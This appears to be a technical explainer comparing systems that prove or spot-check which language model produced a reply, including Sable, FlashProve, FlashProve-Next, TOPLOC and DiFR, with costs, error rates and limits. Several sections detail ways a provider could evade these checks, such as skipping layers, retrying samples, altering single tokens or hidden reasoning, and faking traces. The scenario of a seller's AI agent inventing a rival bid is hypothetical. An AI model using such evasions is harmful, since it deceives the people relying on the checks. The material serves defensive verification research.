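Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, tested Sable on a newer GPU, an RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB of memory. The main model was Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Each test sequence had a prompt of random tokens followed by 16 tokens that the model generated. Sable's prover does the same work whatever the text contains, so random prompts are suitable for measuring proving time. Proving took 92.3 seconds with a prompt of ordinary English and 92.5 seconds with random tokens.

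The table compares the main results. A sequence is one prompt with its reply, and a MiB is about 5% larger than an MB.

| | FlashProve | Sable, one sequence | Sable, four sequences | Sable, one long sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 | One RTX PRO 6000 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Context in tokens | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4 × 4,096 | 16,384 |
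| Reply tokens checked | One by default, all as an option | All 16 | All 16 in each | All 16 |
| Weights hidden | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proving time | About 9 s per request, in batches of 24 | 92.5 s | 253.1 s | 397.5 s |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB | 239.0 MiB | 345.7 MiB |
| Verification time | 17 s (24 threads) | 18.8 s (one core) | 26.8 s (one core) | 40.2 s (one core) |
| Host memory | About 290 GB | 101 GiB | 155 GiB | 175 GiB |
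| Overhead | 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | 50 times | 45 times | 41 times |
| Baseline for overhead | vLLM reading the text on eight H100s | Sable's own integer engine | Sable's own integer engine | Sable's own integer engine |

Sable's times leave out about 24 minutes of compilation, which the operator must do once per machine and GPU type, and the weight commitment, which the operator calculates once per model.

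Proving four sequences together takes only 2.74 times as long as proving one, because they share the work on the weights and on the lookup table. Proving one sequence of 16,384 tokens takes longer than proving four of 4,096, even though the total number of tokens is the same, because a sequence four times as long needs about 16 times as many token comparisons in attention.

These three timings are enough for a rough formula. If m is the length of one sequence in units of 4,096 tokens, the proving time in seconds is about

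T = 39 + 41.5m + 12m².

All sequences in a proof share the 39 seconds of work. The second term grows with the number of tokens and the third with the number of comparisons in attention, and both apply to each sequence separately. A formula with three unknowns will always fit three timings, so the fit alone is not evidence for the formula. But the formula puts attention at about 48% of the work for 16,384 tokens, which agrees with Solberg's statement that attention is about half.

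At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the single 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. Proving four together lowers that to 4.4 cents each, and proving the long sequence costs 28 cents. By the formula, even a very large batch would cost about 3.7 cents per sequence, since each sequence adds 53.5 seconds. FlashProve's nine seconds would cost about 0.6 cents at the same hourly price, but they cover a window a quarter as long.

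Proving time depends on a model's architecture. Sable took 121.8 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens for Qwen3-32B, which has an additional normalization step in its attention layers. It took 84.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, so skipping parameters evidently saves Sable little time. Solberg calculates that Sable's proving time per active parameter and token on this model is 6 to 11 times FlashProve's. On dense models, which use every parameter for each token, Sable roughly matches FlashProve's rate on Maverick.

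Checking the random draw at a temperature of 1.0 added 304 lookups to Sable's roughly 108 billion and 0.08 MiB to the proof. A provider therefore saves practically nothing by leaving the seed out of the proof.

Sable's proofs are so large that a buyer who wanted one for each of 20 messages in a conversation would have to download at least 2.7 GB. Solberg has already cut the proof from 360 MiB by packing the committed values more tightly, and he plans to shrink it further by recursion. The prover would generate a second proof showing that Sable's verifier accepts the large one, and the buyer would download only the second.

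He estimates that the first layer of this would add about 10% to the proving time. The part he has built proves the verifier's hashing, and at its measured speed it would take about 5.5 seconds for a 4,096-token proof. He has not yet built the parts that would prove the rest of the verifier's arithmetic, or the outer layers that would hide the weights. Until those exist, Sable mainly suits occasional audits.

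### Why the overheads are not comparable

From the table, Sable's overhead of 50 looks better than FlashProve's 72 to 94. But the two numbers have different denominators.

Anthropic compared FlashProve with the serving program vLLM running the model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which the model processes text it already has. Prefill takes very little time per token because a GPU can process many tokens at once, while generating a reply is slower because each token depends on the one before. Solberg's baseline includes 16 generated tokens and uses Sable's own integer engine, which is slower than commercial serving software.

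Sable's 92.5-second proof shows how much the choice matters. The first two rows below use measured times for the same job, and the third divides by the prefill time alone. The last row is calculated for a sequence of the same total length, 4,096 tokens, of which the model generates 1,000 one at a time at the speed of Sable's engine.

| What the proving time is divided by | Time without proof | Overhead |
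|---|---|---|
| Sable's engine, prefill and 16 generated tokens | 1.86 s | 50 |
| SGLang in FP8, prefill and 16 generated tokens | About 1.06 s | About 90 |
| SGLang in FP8, prefill only | 0.46 s | About 200 |
| Sable's engine, prefill and 1,000 generated tokens | About 38 s | About 2.4 |

SGLang is another common serving program. On the baseline most like Anthropic's, Sable's overhead ratio is about 200. With a long reply and no batching, the ratio would be only about 2.4, because the reply would take longer to generate while the proof would take roughly the same time. Sable's proving time depends on the combined length of the prompt and reply, and hardly at all on how much of that text the model wrote. Commercial servers generate replies for many users at once, which greatly reduces the server time per token and raises the ratio again.

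Load affects FlashProve's ratio too. A prover running at 110 tokens per second with an overhead of 72 implies that vLLM read about 7,900 tokens per second on each GPU. An overhead of 94 implies about 10,300. FlashProve's overhead was highest at the heaviest load, probably because the serving software used the GPUs more efficiently there, rather than because the prover slowed down. (Song restates the range as 71 to 93.)

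The numerators also differ. FlashProve's time includes the work of hiding the weights, while Sable's does not. DeepProve runs the model to record its intermediate values before starting its proving timer, so *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* adds that time before comparing it with other provers. The paper's baseline is the unmodified model running on the same machine in PyTorch, a general-purpose library for neural networks. Even with DeepProve's time adjusted, the paper does not rank the systems, because it aims to find where the overhead arises, not which prover is fastest.

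GPU-seconds per request are more useful to a provider than any ratio, because they translate directly into money. The buyer of the press cares more about how long the proof takes to arrive and whether it covers the sentence about the rival bid.

### Attestable's claims

Attestable, a company in the same field, announced figures similar to Sable's in August 2026. According to Infobae, the company claims 53 to 77 tokens per second, on a different model from the one Anthropic used.

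Sable's three main tests work out at 41 to 65 tokens per second, so Attestable's speeds would be plausible for a model of about 32 billion parameters. A smaller model would be easier to prove, so the speeds are hard to judge without knowing the model's size. Infobae also reported in early November that Attestable had not published its code, without which outsiders cannot repeat the test or look for a missing condition in the proof. Leaving out checks often makes a prover faster. For now, Attestable's self-reported figures carry less weight than those for FlashProve and Sable, whose developers also measured their own systems but released the programs.

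### What separates these tests from a frontier service

The number of parameters is now less of an obstacle than reproducing the conditions a model runs under. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters on one GPU. It works through the model one layer at a time, so a model with more layers would mostly need more time and host memory.

Context length is the most obvious of these. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, which a seller's hidden prompt alone could fill. Sable reaches 16,384, but many services accept more than 100,000. The formula above gives about 3.8 hours and roughly 9.50 dollars for a proof for 131,072 tokens, with attention making up 90% of the work. This extrapolates far beyond the measurements, so the true figures could be quite different, but the m² term will dominate the work of any prover that checks every comparison.

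Memory would run out well before that. For Sable's longest test, the full record of the calculation has about 600 billion numbers, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Sable stores only one layer at a time and recalculates values when it needs them again. Even so, a single layer of a 32,768-token sequence was too large for the 96 GB GPU, and so was a proof of eight 4,096-token sequences. A prover could split a layer's work into smaller pieces or spread it over several GPUs, but the published tests all use a single GPU.

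Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the provider usually hides it from the customer. The seller's agent might produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before it writes "we accept 8,500". The answer depends on that reasoning, so the proof has to cover all of it without revealing any. If the conversation and the reasoning came to 12,288 tokens, Sable would take about four and a half minutes, but its proofs would expose the reasoning. FlashProve's window is too short for that many tokens.

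Song lists other features of commercial services that a proof would have to handle, including hidden instructions, output from tools, and stored results from earlier turns that the server reuses to save time. His design covers most of these, but the tests so far use small models. In one test, a spot check (a proof covering only a random sample of the computation) took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

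Proofs also arrive much later than replies. According to NVIDIA, the industry benchmark MLPerf requires a server running the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 to produce its first token within 2 seconds and then at least 12.5 tokens per second for each user. At that pace, a 100-token message takes about ten seconds. A FlashProve batch takes 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and when traffic is low, the provider may first have to wait for 24 requests to come in.

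This delay need not matter in a negotiation, because the two agents can keep talking and the buyer's agent can wait for the proof before it commits to a price. The buyer's agent could also ask for a proof of only the message that mentions a rival bid, as long as the seller's agent has to keep the data needed to prove any message and can't predict which one the buyer will choose. But if an agent trades on a market where prices change every second, a proof that arrives four minutes later can only help settle a dispute.

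Proving outputs as fast as a busy service generates them takes a lot of hardware. NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell Ultra chips generate 2,907 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-R1 under those response-time rules. If each proving GPU handles 110 tokens per second, a provider would need about 26 of them for every GPU that serves customers, and more if prompts count too. The chips and models differ, so this is only a rough estimate. A provider could buy that many GPUs for a few important customers, but hardly for everyone.

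The published proofs are for models with public designs. FlashProve works only with mixtures of experts. Sable supports two families of Qwen models, and each new kind of layer needs its own integer rules and conditions. The companies with the most capable models often don't publish even the number of parameters, so outsiders can't calculate how much computation a proof would take for those models. Hiding the architecture, which FlashProve doesn't do, would also require more computation. Song has the prover publish only upper limits on the model's dimensions. To keep the size and timing of a proof from revealing the real dimensions, the prover would probably have to do as much work for a small model as for the largest that the limits allow.

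## Does the proof cover the model that was actually served?

FlashProve and Sable both prove an integer version of a model, while commercial servers normally run the floating-point original. If a provider answers with the original and then tries to prove the reply with the integer version, the proof will often fail, even if the provider is honest.

### Why one model gives different answers

Floating-point results depend on the order of the additions because each result is rounded to a fixed number of digits. The common 16-bit format BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

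A GPU splits a long sum among many processing units, then adds their partial results. The split depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out the operation, and serving software may choose a different kernel for a different batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other customers are using the server.

GPUs usually keep these errors small by adding in a 32-bit format. But Song found that the software library PyTorch, by default, lets the GPU store the partial results of some long sums in BF16. He tested a small Qwen model and checked results from two affected operations. Three quarters of those results had larger errors than 32-bit addition allows, and the largest error was 31 times that limit.

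Most of these errors matter only when the model picks a token. If "another" scores 12.50 and "one" scores 12.49, an error of 0.02 can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, so the rest of the reply may differ too. The same happens with random sampling when the draw falls close to the boundary between two tokens.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) attributes the variation to rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce by simulating the GPU. An inspector who has the weights could then rerun a floating-point calculation and expect exactly the same result. That would be useful for checking monitored data centres, the paper's main focus, but the buyer of the press doesn't have the weights. Another option is to force every GPU to add in the same order, but this can slow inference. Song cites a library that does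 this and slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58 to 98%.

A provider who wants to offer proofs can therefore either serve the integer version or keep the floating-point version and use a proof that tolerates some rounding.

### Serving the integer version

If customers receive the integer version's replies, the proof covers exactly what they got. Solberg assumes that servers will send those replies. But the integer version is a different model from the one the laboratory released, and Sable's proof does not involve the original weights. A buyer who relies on the laboratory's tests needs to know how much the two models differ.

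According to Solberg, the most likely token under FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the BF16 model at 13.7% of positions. These figures don't show which is more accurate, because the methods were tested on different models and FlashProve started from weights that a third party had already compressed to four bits.

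Small differences per token add up over a whole reply. If each token matches with probability a, independently of the others, a reply of n tokens matches completely with probability aⁿ. At 93.2% agreement, a 50-token reply has about a 3% chance of matching completely, and a 100-token reply has less than a 0.1% chance.

FlashProve's developers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's first choices. Ticong reports that none matched at every token, which is about what the rates above predict for replies of a hundred tokens or more. The developers scored the replies without producing full proofs, but a strict check of every token would have rejected all 192. Those rejections would not be evidence of a substituted model.

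Many of the mismatches are probably between tokens that were almost equally likely, so the integer version may still be nearly as good. One way to measure this is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Sable's perplexity was 8.3% higher than the BF16 model's, so it gave the right token about 8% less probability on average. Solberg traces about a third of the gap to storing attention's queries and keys in eight bits.

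He also tested integer versions of two Qwen3 models. Both scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dividing the number scales better between queries and keys removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B without adding to the proving work, so further tuning may well help. FlashProve's developers ran no such tests.

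These losses are small enough for most uses, but a school mathematics score is weak evidence of whether a model invents rival bids. If the original model does so once in a thousand conversations, a modest change in token probabilities could noticeably raise or lower that rate. The laboratory should therefore test the integer version itself and publish its commitment.

### One token or the whole reply

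FlashProve's default single-token check assumes that the model always outputs the most likely token, but most services draw tokens at random. Infobae lists this assumption and the integer arithmetic among the limits that Anthropic acknowledges.

FlashProve's optional check of a whole reply avoids both problems by allowing tokens that the model did not rank first. How much this proves depends on limits that someone has to set. Ticong points out that passing doesn't establish how the text was generated, because another model could have written it as long as the committed model assigns the text's tokens high enough probabilities.

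This is a weakness for the buyer. Once a sentence begins "another customer has", almost any model will give "offered" a high probability as the next word. Even an honest model that would never have started the sentence may give the rest of it high scores. If the limits apply to an average over the reply, one or two unlikely words at the start could easily pass. The buyer's agent would need to know the limits and how often replies from other models pass them.

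Sable checks every generated token exactly, including the random draw. It gives the most likely token a weight of 4,096 and the others proportionally less. Suppose three tokens have weights of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, which add up to 7,168. For each position, Sable derives a number from the seed and scales it to fall below this total. If the result is 5,000, it falls in the second token's range (4,096 to 6,143), so a proof for either of the other tokens would fail. The seed depends on the client's nonce, the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings, so the seller can't choose it freely.

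Rounding these weights also changes the model slightly. A token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top token gets a weight of zero, so it can never be chosen.

Sable's proof also covers the end of the reply. The reply must either end with a stop token, which the model produces when it has finished, or reach a stated maximum length. No stop token may appear earlier. These rules prevent the seller from cutting off the condition in "we accept 8,500 if you collect it by Friday", as long as the buyer's agent also checks the maximum length. Otherwise, a seller who controls the maximum could set it to a few tokens and cut the sentence short.

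### Proving the floating-point run

Song proposes a system, FlashProve-Next, that leaves the model in floating point and proves that its calculations are correct to within ordinary rounding error. He is the only author of the November 2026 preprint and made most of the measurements himself.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights in the format it serves, together with the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and a rounding contract. The contract sets the largest error allowed for each type of operation on the provider's hardware. While the model answers, small additions to the serving software record the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step, forming a trace of the whole calculation.

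After the reply is complete, a separate program commits to the trace. A hash of that commitment and the reply then selects random blocks, each made up of one large operation and the small steps that follow it. The proof recalculates each selected block from its recorded inputs and checks that the result is close enough to the recorded output. Every block starts from the server's recorded numbers, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next as they do when an integer model runs alongside the original.

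To decide whether a number is close enough, Song calculates a separate tolerance for it from the sizes of the terms added to produce it. A fixed percentage could reject honest work. For example, if an output is the sum of 300 and −299, the result is 1, but rounding in BF16 can shift it by up to 599/256, or about 2.3, which is outside a 5% tolerance.

Checking a model's computation against an error tolerance only works for small steps. Checking whole layers at once raised the permitted error for one model to more than 10⁸⁷ times the layer's own contribution, so the check would have accepted anything. When each multiplication was checked separately, all 392,928 honest blocks from two small models stayed within tolerance. When the same model was switched to 4-bit or 8-bit weights, every altered multiplication fell outside the tolerance, although tests on the output text often miss such changes.

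Song's experiments also showed that a provider can skip a layer, record its inputs as zeros, and still pass the check on the multiplication, because any weights multiplied by zero give zero. Skipping every other layer this way saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.011% of the computation counted as bad. Song now counts a block as bad if it or anything up to three steps before it is bad, which raised the bad share to 98.7%.

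A valid proof shows that the provider holds a correct trace for the reply, but not when or on which GPU the provider made it. A provider could generate the text with another model and then run the committed model over it. This is harmless if every token matches what the committed model would have produced with the same random numbers. Producing the trace also takes as much computation as honest inference.

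### How many blocks to check

Checking a sample takes much less work than checking everything, but it can only limit how much of the work is wrong. By default, Song's guarantee covers replies in which at least half the compute or at least half the generated tokens are wrong.

Take one pool of computation in which exactly half the cost is bad. A random sample lands on good work with probability 1/2, so 105 samples all miss the bad work with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheating provider can try again, because adding a new random number to the commitment changes the hash and therefore the sample. With 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of at least one success is at most

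2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

That is half of Song's target of 2⁻⁴⁰, and the other half covers possible failures elsewhere in the proof. With 104 samples, this pool alone would use up the whole target.

The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation for reading the prompt, the computation for generating the reply, and the choice of tokens. With a single pool, a provider could hide cheating in a long conversation. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, generation is only about 5% of the computation, so the provider could write the entire reply with a cheaper model and still do 95% of the computation correctly.

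Catching smaller amounts of cheating takes more samples. If s is the smallest bad share the guarantee covers, the number of samples k must satisfy 2⁶⁴(1 − s)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹.

| Smallest bad share covered | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

If the client supplies the random seed after the provider has committed to its trace, the provider can't keep retrying in private. In this case, Song uses 51 samples per pool and aims for an error of 2⁻²⁰ over 2³⁰ attempts. The client has to record the commitment before revealing the seed, or the provider could change the trace to suit the sample.

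### What fits below the threshold

Song's guarantee doesn't cover a provider that skips just under half the computation in a pool, or replaces just under half the tokens, in every reply. He warns that such a provider could still be accepted, but the checks would almost certainly catch it, because a single bad block in the sample makes the proof fail. If 49% of the computation were bad, one attempt would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰².

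Smaller cheats are a more practical problem. If 5% of the work is bad, about one attempt in 220 passes. Each attempt takes little effort, because the provider only has to change the random number in its commitment and look at the new sample.

The seller of the press may need to change less than 5% of the tokens. Suppose its agent produces 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 50-token message, and both count as generated tokens. If the seller replaces the entire message with one from a model tuned to bluff, at most 2.4% of the tokens are bad, and about one attempt in 13 passes. If it changes only one token, such as part of the price, 95% of attempts pass. Even with 691 samples, the check would miss a single changed token about 71% of the time.

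A seed from the buyer would help against the first of these cheats because the seller would have only one attempt. Checking 51 samples would then catch the replaced message about 72% of the time, but a single changed token only about 2.5% of the time. Checking every visible token wouldn't be enough either, since the seller could insert "claim a rival bid of 9,000" into the hidden reasoning and let the tested model write the message from there.

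Song says his system doesn't prevent small changes to the text, since replacing one token saves a provider no computation. In a negotiation, one token may be worth several hundred euros, so Sable's exact check of every token is much safer.

Some savings on computation also remain possible:

- In a long conversation, a provider can ignore earlier tokens that receive very little attention, because the effect is no larger than rounding. In tests with 32,768 tokens, this could save up to 52 to 55% of the computation, or 33 to 37% if the server recorded one more number for each attention calculation. These are upper limits, since the test assumed that the provider knew in advance which tokens it could ignore.
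- A provider could stop processing the earlier text after the first few layers and record zeros from there on. Song estimates that this would remove about 70% of the total computation while only about 4% counted as bad. He hasn't measured how much it would harm the replies, and leaves it out of scope because checking for it would make proofs much more expensive.

The rounding tolerance also gives the provider some freedom to choose between two tokens that are nearly tied. Song therefore requires the server to calculate the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps this effect to roughly a quarter of a percent at a temperature of 1.

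### How much has been tested

The only run with all 315 samples used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a 152-token conversation. The run included a hidden prompt and hidden reasoning, so it tested the design's main features. But it followed faults back one step instead of the three in the final rule, and the proof took over an hour.

Song also produced a proof for a 4-billion-parameter model. The proof checked four samples of the computation and two of the token choices. If half the tokens were bad, two samples would miss them a quarter of the time, so the proof gives almost no security, though the run shows that the software can handle the model. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered one component, used public weights, and didn't connect the calculation to the reply the server sent.

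The tests against cheating were also small. In one set of 14 cases on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, with 12 samples per proof, the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, including altered weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt. The rounding tolerances have broader support, because honest calculations also stayed within them on four other models, the largest with 30 billion parameters.

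Song's description of the serving software as unmodified is only partly true, because the operator has to turn off the BF16 partial sums and use Song's own sampling rule. Turning off the partial sums and calculating the final scores in 32 bits reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7% on the smallest model, and the new sampling rule reduced it by 3.8 to 7.2%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, recording the trace reduced throughput by 1.2 to 13.1%, with the largest loss at eight simultaneous requests and long prompts. A provider may still prefer this to replacing its model with an integer version.

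### When a provider doesn't produce a proof

A proof can be missing even when the prover is honest. Sable's integer version has no defined answer if a number in the calculation grows beyond its permitted range, so the prover can't produce a proof. If the model's weights are open, the buyer can have someone repeat the calculation to confirm that this happened.

At a positive temperature, a seller could also refuse requests on purpose until the buyer's nonce produces a seed that leads to a convenient bluff. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or have the server commit to answering before it receives the nonce.

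A provider that serves the floating-point version of a closed model but proves the integer version can leak information through failed proofs, even if it is honest. The proof is most likely to fail where two tokens have almost equal scores, so a competitor who sends many prompts and notes which replies come without a proof can gradually learn about scores the provider meant to hide. Batch size affects rounding, so a failure might also reveal something about other customers' requests.

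Making failures very rare doesn't solve this. If one reply in 2²⁰ (about a million) fails, someone who sends 2²⁰ requests has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Song argues that the provider can't hide the problem by announcing an outage, because the announcement would depend on the same hidden numbers.

Song's tolerances are therefore wide enough that an honest calculation should never fail, provided the GPU's kernels round as the contract specifies. The PyTorch default shows that ordinary software can violate this condition. If that happens, Song would have the provider disclose the failure and then correct or withdraw the configuration, so that only requests made before the change can leak anything.

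## What do cheaper checks without trusted chips give up?

Even Song's spot checks are slow. Other researchers have developed checks that need much less computation but fall short of a proof. Some add only milliseconds to the operator's work, but the buyer has to accept an assumption that a full proof doesn't need, or do work that a proof would avoid.

### Opening a few paths through the calculation

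*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, treats a model as layers of neurons. Each neuron j holds one number, its activation, which depends on the activations in the layer before it:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

where w_ij are the weights and φ is a curved function. The operator runs the model, records every activation, and commits to the record with a Merkle tree, as Sable does. The client then picks a random neuron in the last layer. The operator opens that neuron's activation, the activations that feed into it, and the weights between them, and the client checks the equation. Next, the client picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

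The check follows a path that includes a neuron from every layer, because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. Checking scattered neurons would be simpler, but a check in an early layer would usually pass even if the wrong model produced the output.

Committing to the record for Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds on a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 GPU, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. The client's check took about 12 milliseconds. The opened data was about 3.4 MB. Half of it was weights, which the client needs because it holds only a commitment to the model.

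The method assumes trace separation, meaning that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations. Anchuri and colleagues prove that if this holds, and if a random path nearly always reveals the difference, the chance of missing a substituted model is at most the sum of the two failure rates. They tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. On 25 texts, the average difference in activations grew from about 0.013 in the earliest part of the model to 0.267 in the last. That supports the assumption for these two models, but nobody has proved that it holds for others.

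An operator could also write the reply with another model and then forge a record to fit the committed weights. The researchers tried three ways of doing this:

- They adjusted the activations of Llama-2-7B step by step towards a chosen output. Over about 3.5 million paths, the forged activations never came closer than 0.373 to the real ones.
- They worked backwards from the output by inverting the weight matrices, using a tiny network that classifies irises. No forgery passed with a tolerance of 0.0001, but 73% passed with a tolerance of 0.1.
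- They swapped the scores of Llama's most and least likely tokens, then searched for activations that would produce the swapped scores. The smallest difference from the real activations was 0.031.

These results offer limited reassurance because they measure how far the forged activations are from the real ones, which the client never sees. The client checks only whether each opened number follows from the numbers before it. The seller of the press could run the right model honestly and then raise a single token's score in the last layer. Llama 2 has 32,000 possible tokens, so a random path would have a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting at the altered score. The client would need to check about 22,000 paths, or roughly 75 GB of data, for an even chance of catching the change.

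Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that a single path finds one altered neuron in a layer of N with a probability of at most 1/N, and they leave security against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. Their method works better against an operator who runs a cheaper model on thousands of requests, because this alters most of the record each time and gives many chances to catch the operator.

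The client also has to choose the path after the operator commits. If the path were instead derived from a hash of the commitment, as in Fiat–Shamir, the operator could retry until the path missed the altered part. No secure non-interactive version exists yet, so an arbitrator who looks at the opened path months later can't be sure that the client and operator didn't choose it together.

### Hiding a test inside a private request

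Some methods let a server run a model on a prompt it can't read. With fully homomorphic encryption, the server computes on encrypted data. With secure multi-party computation, several servers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, point out that a server that can't read the request also can't tell which part of it is a test.

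The user takes three test tokens from a public list and inserts them at random positions in the prompt. A trusted party has already calculated the scores that the right model gives after those tokens. The user also sets the attention step so that the test tokens and the real prompt don't affect each other. The server runs the model on everything and returns the scores for every position. The user then compares the test tokens' scores with those on the list.

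The scores can distinguish a model from slightly altered versions of it. When Pal and colleagues ran the same model with different batch sizes, the scores for a test sequence differed by at most 10.9 in total. A single training step on one text changed the scores by at least 471, and storing the weights in 8 bits changed them by at least 3,499. A limit of 15 to 20 would separate every honest run from every altered model in these tests, which used models of up to 8 billion parameters. However, multi-party computation often approximates functions such as softmax, which could make the scores from honest runs differ more.

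The server can cheat by processing only some of the positions and making up the rest. With 100 real tokens and three test tokens, a server that skips one position at random avoids the test tokens 97% of the time. Even if it does this for every token of a 50-token reply, with the test tokens in new positions each time, it escapes detection about 30% of the time. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using this version on its own with multi-party computation.

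The second version adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to every real token. A small program on the user's side then predicts from the results which pattern was added. A server that skipped a token would have to guess the pattern, with a 1% chance of success. The program predicts correctly about 99% of the time, but the user accepts a reply only if the prediction is right at every position. If the errors were independent, an honest server would fail on 72% of 128-token prompts. The errors may well cluster, which would lower that figure, but the user would probably still have to tolerate a few wrong predictions.

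The second version, which uses a two-party system called SIGMA, took 22.1 seconds to generate one token with Llama-2-7B, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. A 100-token reply took 38 minutes instead of ten hours. Pal and colleagues describe this as about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method, but zkLLM is no longer the best. zkLLM's time grows with every generated token, whereas Sable and FlashProve prove a whole reply in one pass. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) cites a FlashProve time of 58.8 seconds for one request of 1,024 tokens, on a model more than 50 times the size of Llama-2-7B. The second version has therefore probably lost its speed advantage over zero-knowledge proofs.

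The method also needs public weights and at least one server that doesn't collude with the others. It suits a customer who rents computing power and writes the whole prompt. The buyer of the press doesn't write the seller's hidden prompt, so it couldn't prepare the request.

### Letting the client do part of the work

Merbaum and colleagues built Maverick, a system unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, and tested it on a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. The server does the multiplications by weight matrices, which are most of the computation, and the client does everything else. The client also checks the server's multiplications with a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm.

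Suppose the server has to multiply the matrix M = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] by x = (1, 2), and returns y = (17, 23). The client picks random numbers r = (2, 3) and calculates

rM = (31, 36), then (rM)·x = 31 + 72 = 103

r·y = 34 + 69 = 103.

If the server had returned 24 instead of 23, the second result would be 106.

Calculating rM takes as long as calculating Mx, so this saves no time for a single multiplication. Merbaum and colleagues use an r that is almost all zeros, which is quick but would miss most single errors. They therefore first apply an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over many positions. Anyone can encode a public matrix once, in advance, and others can check the result.

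With a fast connection, a laptop without a separate GPU received and checked 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU handled 24 to 33. The server did almost no extra work. Maverick rounds the model to integers for each multiplication, but the client converts back to floating point between multiplications, so perplexity changed by only 0.2%.

Unlike trace separation, this guarantee is mathematical, and the buyer doesn't have to assume anything about how models differ. An optional mode hides the prompt from the server. But the client has to know the whole input, including any prompt the provider would normally hide from it, and the weight matrices have to be public.

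### Running the text through the model again

A verifier that has the weights can check a finished reply by running it through the model in one pass, as long as the check allows for rounding differences.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator saves a 258-byte fingerprint every 32 tokens. It contains the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer and their positions. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. The verifier recalculates the saved activations and counts how many differ in their exponent, the power of two that sets a floating-point number's size.

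Across different GPUs and attention software, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed when the operator was honest. When the operator added a short hidden prompt telling the model to praise tacos, at least 67 differed, and with a different model at least 125 did. With a limit of 38, the test raised no false alarms and missed no substitutions. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after studying error statistics from the same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence about models they didn't test. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

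Creating the fingerprint takes about a quarter of a millisecond per token on a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking it takes 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check work while training a model on strangers' computers. Checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation. The project could check a random sample, reward valid work, and penalize invalid work.

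The penalty has to be large enough. If cheating earns g, a caught operator loses L, and the verifier checks a fraction c of replies, honesty pays when

cL > g.

If a bluff about a rival bid is worth 500 euros to the seller and the verifier checks 1% of messages, the penalty has to exceed 50,000 euros to deter it. The buyer would do better to check the one message that mentions the bid.

A more serious gap in TOPLOC is that its fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. The operator can write the text with a small model, run the large one over it once, and save a genuine fingerprint. The seller could even type "another customer has offered 9,000 euros" by hand.

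*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) closes most of this gap by fixing the random seed. Serving software commonly adds random noise, scaled by the temperature, to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise. Suppose the reply begins "We have", and the model scores "another" at 4.0 and "no" at 3.5. If the noise is 0.2 for "another" and 1.0 for "no", the totals are 4.2 and 4.5, so the model should write "no". If the seller's agent writes "another", that token falls 0.3 short of the highest total. Rounding can reverse a near tie, but it seldom produces a large shortfall.

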